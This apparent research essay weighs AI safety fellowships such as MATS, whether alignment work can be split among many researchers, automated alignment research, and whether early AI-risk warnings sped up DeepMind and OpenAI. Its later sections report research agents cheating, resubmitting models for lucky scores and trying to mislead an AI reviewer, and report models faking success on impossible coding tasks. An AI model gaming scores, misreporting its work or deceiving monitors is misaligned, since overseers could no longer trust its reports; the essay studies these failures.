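More recent figures cover more people but give less detail. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives 75% for those who graduated before 2026. Both are advertisements for new cohorts. The fall could mean that recent graduates are doing worse, or only that they have had less time to find jobs. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 78% from 2024, which had no separate category for security.

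If the 75% is about right, MATS has supplied a large part of the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a total of 446 fellows over the programme's first four years. Three-quarters of them is about 330 people, or 30% of the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's count for 2025. His count leaves out independent researchers and many others, so the actual share is lower, though still large.

MATS's long-term career data show an 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities jobs, which is less favourable than the 2024 survey result. If the ratio applies to the same alumni as the 75% figure, about 9% work on capabilities and 16% do something else. The two sources may differ because career data also cover people who ignore surveys, or because later cohorts differ from earlier ones.

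MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another unsigned analysis from the same website as the one on selection, treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Thirty-two respondents said MATS had helped them with research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

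These answers matter because skills and credentials help the field in different ways. A fellow who learns to run better experiments adds research skill to the field. But one who gets a job because MATS looks good on a résumé may have beaten someone equally able who didn't get into MATS, in which case the employer would have hired a safety researcher anyway.

### Are the fellows getting better?

Counts of people in safety jobs also don't measure how good those people are at the work. Someone from MATS said on LessWrong in 2025 that the programme's standards had risen with every cohort, and cited higher ratings from mentors, better job placements and better coding scores. A critic replied that the median fellow had obviously been getting worse, and that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The person from MATS disagreed.

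*MATS fellow selection* offers some evidence on the ratings that doesn't fit either account very well. In each of four recent cohorts, mentors gave fellows an average score between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with no clear trend. Applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any more highly afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the test, because nearly everyone who got in had a good score, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

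Much of the disagreement is about what makes a good fellow. The person from MATS accepted that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments, and said that MATS had tried running workshops on AI strategy but they attracted little interest. The critic cares more about whether fellows understand the risk and can judge for themselves what needs doing. A fellow who is excellent at experiments but uninterested in existential risk could get a top rating and a job on a safety team. The critic would still count that as a failure of recruitment, regardless of whether the field needs the fellow's research.

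### Jobs inside AI companies

It is hard to find out how many alumni join frontier AI companies. *Apply to MATS 9.0* says that more than 200 alumni were working at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute. It doesn't break down this total by role or separate companies from government and non-profits.

The 2025 alumni survey covers where alumni work, but its figures are hard to believe. In the most recent cohort, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Either those categories overlap almost completely or the data contain a mistake.

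The dataset of fellows from nine programmes gives a more plausible number: about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This is a rough estimate, because the dataset's compiler used AI tools to extract the information and judged by eye who worked on safety. The dataset also covers governance fellowships and one for journalists, whose alumni are less likely to build AI models than those of MATS.

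Some alumni aim for the AI companies. MATS says that fellows in the stream run by Anthropic's researchers often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* argued that MATS should regard its emphasis on technical researchers who want to work at such companies as part of its design. By comparison, two-thirds of the fellows at ERA, another fellowship, were going to work on governance or technical governance.

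In the 2024 survey, alumni chose their own categories. Those on safety teams at the companies generally chose alignment, and a few chose both alignment and capabilities. Job titles also don't establish whether someone works on safety. Anthropic's fellowship has tracks in safety, security, reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Someone who learns to train models more efficiently there might use the skill for safety research or for building the next product.

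How jobs are classified can change the result a good deal. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 75 work in safety and 9 in capabilities, close to the reported ratio of 8:1. Suppose also that 20 of the 75 are on safety teams at frontier AI companies. Someone who thinks those teams mainly help the companies build better products would count all 20 as working in capabilities. That would leave 55 in safety and 29 in capabilities, or about 2:1.

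### Would they have done it anyway?

A programme that rejects 17 of every 18 applicants could report excellent careers just by picking people who were going to succeed, even if it taught them nothing. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of fellows MATS brought into the field.

Some evidence suggests the share isn't tiny. Only about 15% of the MATS fellows in the dataset had done another AI safety fellowship first, so most weren't moving from one programme to the next. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is vague, and respondents were guessing what would have happened otherwise. Fellows made a similar guess in 2023, when they rated how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, and the average was 7.2 out of 10.

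Mentors' forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate what fellows learned on the programme from the ability they arrived with. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, after the programme, mentors thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year and 16% could found a new safety organisation.

A better test would compare fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out. MATS could start with the roughly 63 people it put on its waiting list for summer 2026. Suppose that two years later, 75% of the fellows who narrowly got in and 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed out are working on safety. MATS would then have changed the careers of about 15 in every 100 such fellows, a fifth of the number that its own statistics suggest.

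One cohort wouldn't be enough to measure this. With about 60 people in each group, a difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Combining four cohorts of that size would halve the margin to about 8 points. The groups would also have to be similar at the start. That seems likely near the cut-off, since what MATS knew from fellows' applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in their later ratings, depending on the cohort.

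Even then, some people on the waiting list would do another fellowship or get into MATS the following year, so the comparison would show what MATS adds to the other routes into the field, not what would happen if all of them disappeared. It would also leave out people who lose a job to a MATS graduate. If the number of jobs were fixed, MATS could greatly improve its fellows' chances while adding nobody to the field.

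The cost of a career change depends heavily on the same unknown share:

cost per career change = cost per fellow ÷ share of fellows whose careers the programme changes

*MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists a stipend of $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, or about $17,500, and $7,680 a month during the extension. If three-quarters of fellows stay for a six-month extension, stipends would average about $52,000 per fellow. Computing could add as much as $44,000 per technical fellow during the first 12 weeks, and MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and staff.

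| Share of fellows whose careers change | Stipend cost per career change |
|---|---|
| 60% | $87,000 |
| 30% | $173,000 |
| 15% | $347,000 |
| 5% | $1,040,000 |

These are minimum costs, because they include only stipends. But fellows do research while at MATS, so some of the money pays for direct work as well as training. MATS could perhaps also spend less on some fellows, since 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend.

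## Does adding researchers, human or AI, speed up the hardest work?

Even if MATS changed the career of every fellow it accepted, the hardest research might go no faster. In a LessWrong exchange with azergante, Raemon wrote that today's programmes expand the parts of AI safety that are reasonably easy to expand, and that those mostly aren't the parts holding the field back. The exchange includes a link to a post called *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*. People carrying bricks stack, because ten of them move about ten times as many bricks as one. People disagree about whether researchers do, since ten people who all need the same missing idea may wait almost as long for it as one person would.

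The usual candidate for the hardest work is aligning superintelligence. Very few people work on this directly, according to *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, a short post by two people who work on other parts of AI safety. They could name the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter put the number at a few hundred by also counting research on today's models that may carry over to stronger ones, such as interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. McAleese counted 600 technical researchers in 2025, so the share working on the hardest problem could range from a tiny fraction to about half, depending on which research counts.

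### Why researchers drift towards easier problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compared most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He assumed that most safety researchers were looking in the wrong place and tried to explain how they ended up there.

In his example, Alice and Bob both join a programme like MATS. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on problems like Bob's.

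Wentworth accepts that the same thing would happen if Bob's problem were the right one to work on. So the story shows that the popularity of Bob's work is poor evidence that it's useful, not that the work is useless.

Funders can't easily correct this, because they can see that Bob has produced something but find it much harder to tell whether it will matter. A funder who isn't an expert can hire one, but then has to judge the adviser. Excluding frauds doesn't solve this either, because a researcher who is sincerely mistaken will defend an approach just as confidently as one who is right.

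The shortage of mentors has a similar effect, because a new MATS cohort mostly extends its mentors' research agendas. If only a few people are making progress on the hardest problems, and each can supervise only a few others, a programme can grow quickly only by adding other kinds of research.

Wentworth also thinks that people flinch away from hard problems. Carol, another of his invented researchers, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the problem. She can't see how to begin working on that, so within seconds she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason for the switch, perhaps that the easier version is useful progress or that near-term AI will solve the rest.

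He blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which he says mostly bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the hardest problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that no short course can replace the years of study. He would recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

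A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that Wentworth had got easily checked facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS fellows. Kidd, who now directs MATS, has reported that most fellows have a postgraduate degree in a technical subject or are studying for one. He came to AI risk during a physics PhD and had Wentworth as his mentor on the programme. But Wentworth doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people the same general technical skill as one in physics, so the fellows' degrees do little to resolve the disagreement.

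The same reviewer made a better objection, that choosing problems you can make progress on is often correct. If one problem matters ten times as much as another, but a researcher is fifty times less likely to make progress on it, she does five times as much good by working on the easier one. Wentworth would have to argue that the easier problem contributes almost nothing to aligning superintelligence. He links to other essays for that argument, and people who work on the easier problems mostly don't accept it.

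Even people who like his kind of research are divided. He praised ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, as a place where people were making progress, but one of its organisers thought it was silly of him to dismiss nearly all other alignment research. Another researcher pointed out that most work in any field is poor, but a few people still do good work. If so, the quality of the typical fellow matters less than whether a programme brings in a few more exceptional ones.

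### Work that can't be divided

Better selection could fix the problems Wentworth describes, but Nate Soares of MIRI makes an argument that would apply even if every researcher were brilliant and chose the right problem. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those person-years can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

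If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces of work. Research that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work, because the long pieces will finish a year late. Soares uses this example to answer people who say their research advances alignment more than capabilities. His answer also applies to the claim that a recruitment programme helps whenever it improves the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers.

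By Soares's numbers, forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the divisible work. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. He adds that, realistically, perhaps a tenth of the people on the divisible work would do it correctly, and only half the time. The divisible work would then need 720 people instead of 36, only a little more than the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count.

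Soares made the numbers up, so what matters is which kinds of research resemble the long pieces. Observing how current models behave is easy to divide because many people can do it at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals may be harder to divide. Soares thinks technical fields often build up around subtly bad concepts until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to look at it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, even if the world's best minds join in.

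More researchers help only to the extent that the work splits into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that if two teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

Nobody has measured how far alignment research can be divided among people working in parallel. The LessWrong question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* received one answer citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that it is, and another citing a podcast in which Paul Christiano appears to disagree.

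In the comments on *PSA*, one person argued that nearly every major science grew by trial and error with a narrow understanding, and that the deeper theory usually came later. If alignment is like that, it divides fairly well, since many people can try things at once. Someone else brought up general relativity. Einstein had the central principle in 1907 and published his field equations in 1915, and physicists first detected the gravitational waves he predicted in 2015. The eight years before the equations look a lot like one of Soares's long pieces of work.

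Another commenter pointed out that learning by trial and error would require somebody to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Many alignment researchers hope to avoid this by aligning systems slightly more capable than people, then using those systems to help align the next ones. In that case, researchers may only need methods that work for the earliest superintelligent systems, provided those systems have enough time to align their successors.

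### Counting safety papers

A growing field might publish more papers even if adding researchers didn't speed up the hardest work, and the number of AI safety papers has grown. A project with a grant from BlueDot Impact used a language model to sort papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

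| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, and most of that growth came from researchers outside the organised field. McAleese's count of people grew less than threefold over the same years. Researchers surely didn't become five times as productive, so the two counts must cover different people. The project could get the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and found links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders for only 150 of them.

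MATS was the lead organisation on 48 conference papers, about 2% of the total and more than any other organisation. This count excludes blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much safety research appears, and the search for links missed perhaps a tenth of the links. Even so, it is hard to credit the whole increase to training programmes.

Interpretability accounts for 657 papers and training models to behave well for another 457. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making that Soares wants more people to do, accounts for 27. Wentworth would expect this pattern, but so would someone who thinks researchers sensibly went where they could make progress. The classifier graded how central safety was to each paper, not how much the paper reduced the risk. The project's researchers found that language models are bad at judging risk reduction and that even people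 disagree with each other about it.

Buck Shlegeris runs a research group, so he is better placed than most to compare the two approaches. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive". He also said that a rule of thumb that would have steered people away from working on MATS early on had turned out badly wrong.

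His organisation represents the other philosophy, so he had little reason to flatter MATS, although he was talking to one of its funders. He was judging how much research he was glad to have, which is a slightly different question from the one in the dispute about stacking. Wentworth could agree that MATS had produced as much good research as Redwood and still think that neither had addressed the hardest problem.

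### What employers say they lack

Employers don't put much trust in publications either. MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and found that they learn most about a candidate from having worked with them directly, or from a trusted colleague who has. Standard academic references are nearly useless because, as one interviewee complained, every professor thinks their students are brilliant.

Most technical organisations currently want what the interviewers call Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. But most interviewees expect Connectors, who come up with entirely new approaches, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. The hardest skill to find or teach is research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. Some organisations said a three-month fellowship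 is often too short to tell whether a fellow can do well without close supervision.

This partly supports the critics. For now, employers mostly want people to extend existing agendas, and programmes struggle to produce people who can create new ones. Vacancies are also a biased guide to what the field needs, because employers can't advertise for help with an approach nobody has thought of yet.

MATS Research interviewed fewer people on the policy side. Those interviewees complained that technically strong candidates often don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and how policy gets made. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government.

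A LessWrong post from April 2026 claims in its title that the biggest gap in AI safety is generalists, not researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post similarly said that much recruitment effort was moving towards policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters and people who can communicate. These skills are common outside AI safety, so these shortages are probably easier to fill than a shortage of research taste. Filling them would let existing researchers do more of what they already do. That might save a researcher some time on paperwork, but it wouldn't much shorten one of Soares's long pieces of work that takes 25 years.

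None of these forecasts has much of a track record. When a reader asked how well an earlier report from 2024 had held up, MATS Research replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought the report had been broadly right.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI could quickly supply far more researchers than any fellowship. The most detailed test so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They worked with Anthropic and built teams of automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to fix one of ten known faults in a small open-source model, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

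Four AI agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. They shared results in a forum and on a leaderboard. The rules banned the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the tests, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

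For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Training that raises how often a model tells the truth from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero, while one that closed 30% on all three would get 30%. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities was also rejected.

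For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers provided 30 ideas for comparison. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

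However, the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try again after every score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also warn that the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better than it really was. The human researchers may also not have been the strongest available, since people at frontier AI companies have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

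The cost difference is large enough to matter anyway. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each human was paid $150 an hour. Five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the graphics processors, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours.

The experiment also gives some evidence about stacking. Without the shared forum, the agents working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls tools like the forum "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing and combining it.

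The agents' work added up without much variety in their ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. Across the ten faults, the range of ideas stayed the same or narrowed slightly while the scores rose. Working this way is good for improving a known technique, and it looks very much like Bob's kind of research.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan of using each AI system to align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test that covers only the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

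### When nobody can check the answer

Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers lack such measures for much of alignment. Nobody can safely release a superintelligent system to see whether it does something terrible. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the superintelligent system.

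People are bad at that kind of judgement, and they have no known correct answers to check against. An AI system that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

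Studies that are good individually can still lead to a bad conclusion together if they share a blind spot. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if the tests fail independently, but 30% if they always fail together. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand reassuring studies by such agents could provide little more evidence than one.

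Even the measurable work had to be monitored for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they did.

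The same systems can also speed up capabilities research. With coding tests in place of the honesty tests, much the same set-up would presumably look for ways to make models better at coding. Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research, because success there is usually easier to measure, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues share the concern, since some alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow.

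The best reply is that AI companies will automate capabilities research whatever safety researchers do. In the earlier made-up race, dangerous AI is about 9.5 years away after a recruitment programme, and the solution is 8 years away. If AI triples the output of capabilities researchers, the danger arrives in about 3.2 years. Safety researchers still need 8 years if they refuse to use AI and 4 years if it doubles their output, both of which are too late. If AI triples their output, they need 2.7 years and finish in time.

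So safety researchers in this example lose if they abstain or if AI raises their output by less than about two and a half times. The reply fails if their own work on automation lets the companies automate capabilities sooner. It also assumes that the work can be divided. AI might shorten Soares's long pieces too, if a system could do in weeks the rethinking that takes a person years, but people would find a radically new way of understanding minds among the hardest results to check.

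### Will newcomers fall behind AI?

Some people think it is already late to train human researchers. The commenter on Bergal's post who guessed that half of new entrants might never catch up with AI systems would therefore put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that capacity-building attracts very able people who will use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed about the five years, but expected people without some minimum understanding of AI safety to end up managing AI agents, a job that another AI agent could soon do.

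Employers report something similar among engineers. According to MATS Research, senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. If research works the same way, AI makes experienced people more valuable and gives newcomers fewer chances to gain experience.

One result weakens the case that human research taste will keep its value. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents had read the same literature in both groups, so the experiment tested only whether a person's choice of starting point helped. People had still decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and Bowkis and colleagues think those judgements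 are the hardest to automate safely.

One commenter on Bergal's post had a different reply to the worry about newcomers, which was that most of their value would come from outside research, mainly from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake, and from building tools that help countries or companies cooperate. The person who had raised the worry objected that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer chances to advance, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them. This is more of a problem for a fellowship built around research projects than for the government placements the policy employers asked for.

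## Did early warnings about superintelligence speed up the race?

Long before AI safety fellowships existed, people worried about AI tried to multiply their efforts by warning others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI under another name in 2000, has warned for more than twenty years that powerful AI could kill everyone. Some of the people he reached went on to start or fund the leading AI companies.

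In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. In the post, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman also credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

Even if Altman is right about all this, the warnings may not have backfired. They backfired only if they influenced the founders, if the companies would otherwise have started later or not at all, and if the earlier start left the world in more danger than it would have faced without the warnings. The evidence of influence is strong, the evidence on timing is patchy, and people mostly have to argue about the danger without evidence.

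### DeepMind and the introduction to Peter Thiel

Yudkowsky started out wanting to build AGI himself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who met him when Yudkowsky was a teenager, recalls in DT Next's *DoomsdAI* (a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile) that Yudkowsky thought AGI was coming soon and that only he was clever enough to create it. Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic as he learned how hard it would be to make such a system care about people.

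Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three co-founders, and strongly influenced the early AI investments of venture capitalist Peter Thiel. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first major investor. Google bought the company in 2014.

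Yudkowsky clearly helped DeepMind, but it's less clear that his warnings did. Hagey writes that he at first advocated speeding up the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. Someone could learn from him that AGI was possible and important without also learning to fear it. If he had talked about AGI but not its dangers, he might have helped DeepMind about as much.

Fear did play some part in why people built AI, though. The political scientist Yascha Mounk pointed out to Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind book *The Infinity Machine*, that people kept setting out to make AI safe and ending up at the forefront of building it, at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Mallaby agreed and said he had found this stunning.

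### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

Elon Musk's alarm about AI had several sources. Ben Hoffman's 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* describes how arguments from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded Musk that AI was worth worrying about. At first Musk thought a colony on Mars might save humanity. When Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, visited his rocket factory, Musk told him that people needed somewhere to hide if AI went rogue. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them to Mars. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

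Hassabis, one of the people who frightened Musk about AI, was building it himself, which complicates the claim that the warnings sped up the race. Musk might well have met him even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about AI risk. But Musk was already talking about AI going rogue when Hassabis made his remark, and without that worry he might have taken it as a joke.

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others. According to Fortune (2023), they made it a non-profit in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead would become a monopoly. In a May 2015 email that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman had told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do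 it first. Hagey adds that Altman had talked to Thiel about DeepMind's progress.

According to DT Next, Altman has also said that Yudkowsky played a critical part in OpenAI's founding, and has raised the idea of a Nobel Peace Prize for him. The influence must have come through Yudkowsky's ideas rather than personal contact, because Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met.

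Altman's account is first-hand, but he gave it more than seven years later, and it concerns a man who had been blaming him for endangering everyone. Smoking Robot interpreted the post as a retort. Altman may have exaggerated the man's role in causing the problem to annoy him. Still, his account fits what others report about Musk.

People also disagree about how much Altman shared Musk's fear. In a review on W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist*, Hagey's biography of Altman, Tim Wu writes that Altman turned "Musk's paranoia" into enormous sums of money. If Wu is right, the warnings may have influenced OpenAI mainly by frightening Musk, its backer. That would still count as influence, because a new laboratory needs money whatever its founder believes.

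### Would the companies have started anyway?

A company speeds up AI only by how much sooner it does the work than someone else would have. If another investor would have backed DeepMind six months after Thiel did, the introduction to Thiel brought its research forward by about six months, even if DeepMind later brought AGI much closer.

Legg would probably have worked on AGI somewhere, since he had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before the introduction to Thiel. If Altman is right about how strange AGI seemed at the time, investors were harder to find than ideas, and replacing Thiel could have taken years, though nobody has shown that it would have. The claim that the warnings changed the timing is therefore plausible but weakly supported for DeepMind.

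The claim is stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind because OpenAI could depend on Yudkowsky in two ways instead of one. Its founders started it mainly because they were worried about AI and about Google controlling it through DeepMind, and Yudkowsky had contributed to both worries. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. If there is a 30% chance that DeepMind would never have got going without him, there is at least a 30% chance that OpenAI wouldn't have either. If there is also a 50% chance that, even with DeepMind in place, nobody would have founded OpenAI without the warnings, the chance that OpenAI owes its existence to him rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

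None of this shows how much sooner powerful AI arrived. Computer chips were getting cheaper anyway, and many researchers with no interest in superintelligence were improving neural networks. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that people from effective altruism later made scaling up language models look like a safe bet, when it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on them. That argument is about what safety-minded researchers did after joining the companies, and henryaj admits that it might all have happened without them.

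The warnings also drew people to work at AI companies. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing Harry Potter fan fiction to teach people his way of reasoning. The reporter who wrote the New York Times profile says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him the story inspired their choice of career. But some of them would surely have become AI engineers anyway, and a few may be working on safety because of the story.

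### Why a second careful company could make things worse

When OpenAI was less than two years old, Hoffman argued that creating it had backfired. He thought DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, and that OpenAI had made that lead less secure.

If a company is 24 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs 12 months for safety checks, it can finish them and still come first. If the rival is only six months behind, doing all the checks means losing by six months. The leader may then skip some of them, especially if it trusts itself more than the other company. The rival sees it hurrying and hurries too, so each company makes the other more dangerous, even if both are run by people who sincerely care about safety.

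OpenAI also planned to publish its research for everyone to use, which Hoffman feared would help groups that cared less about safety. The racing argument depends partly on how AI develops. If progress stays gradual even past the human level, people may have time to correct their mistakes. Hoffman was most worried about a system that improves itself faster than anyone can respond, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake.

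He thought OpenAI's work probably had nothing to do with superintelligence. In that case, he expected it to do harm by taking money and attention away from people working on the long-run problem. Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever had just gone to OpenAI, and it was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined.

In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that these systems would lead to anything dangerous. Someone who had worked at a machine-learning start-up replied to Hoffman that most models still had trouble with reading comprehension, and that his colleagues couldn't see how they would suddenly turn into a superintelligence. That reply looks much weaker now that OpenAI's language models have become some of the most capable AI systems in the world. As a result, the part of Hoffman's argument about racing now matters more than the part he thought more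 likely.

Altman mostly equivocated when Hagey asked him how turning OpenAI into a for-profit company had apparently brought about the arms race it once wanted to avoid, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* (2025). And henryaj thinks American companies that raced to stay ahead of China may have set off the race they feared, since a Chinese laboratory has now released a cheap model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best.

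The columnist Eric Markowitz quotes Yudkowsky telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity probably wouldn't survive. In a remark collected by the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky said OpenAI came out of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster, and called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, OpenAI was trying to stop a secret elite from getting hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

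But he was blaming the founders for choosing the wrong remedy, which isn't the same as regretting that he warned them. A warning can still backfire if people predictably respond to it badly. A warning about superintelligence contains at least two messages, that AI could become enormously powerful and that it could be deadly. Believing only the first gives someone a reason to build it, and believing both can give him an even stronger reason if he also thinks that others will build it anyway and that he would be more careful.

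### Counting the field as well as the companies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Bergal's post that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must count its benefits just as broadly. He cited the public record of concern about AI and pointed out that the community is one of the few places people turn to when they want to work out what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm the companies did by speeding up AI.

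Bergal finds this broadly persuasive. She thinks a world without the movement would be worse off overall, because it would face the same risks more blindly. She also doubts that AI would have arrived late enough in that world for society to have become much better at handling it.

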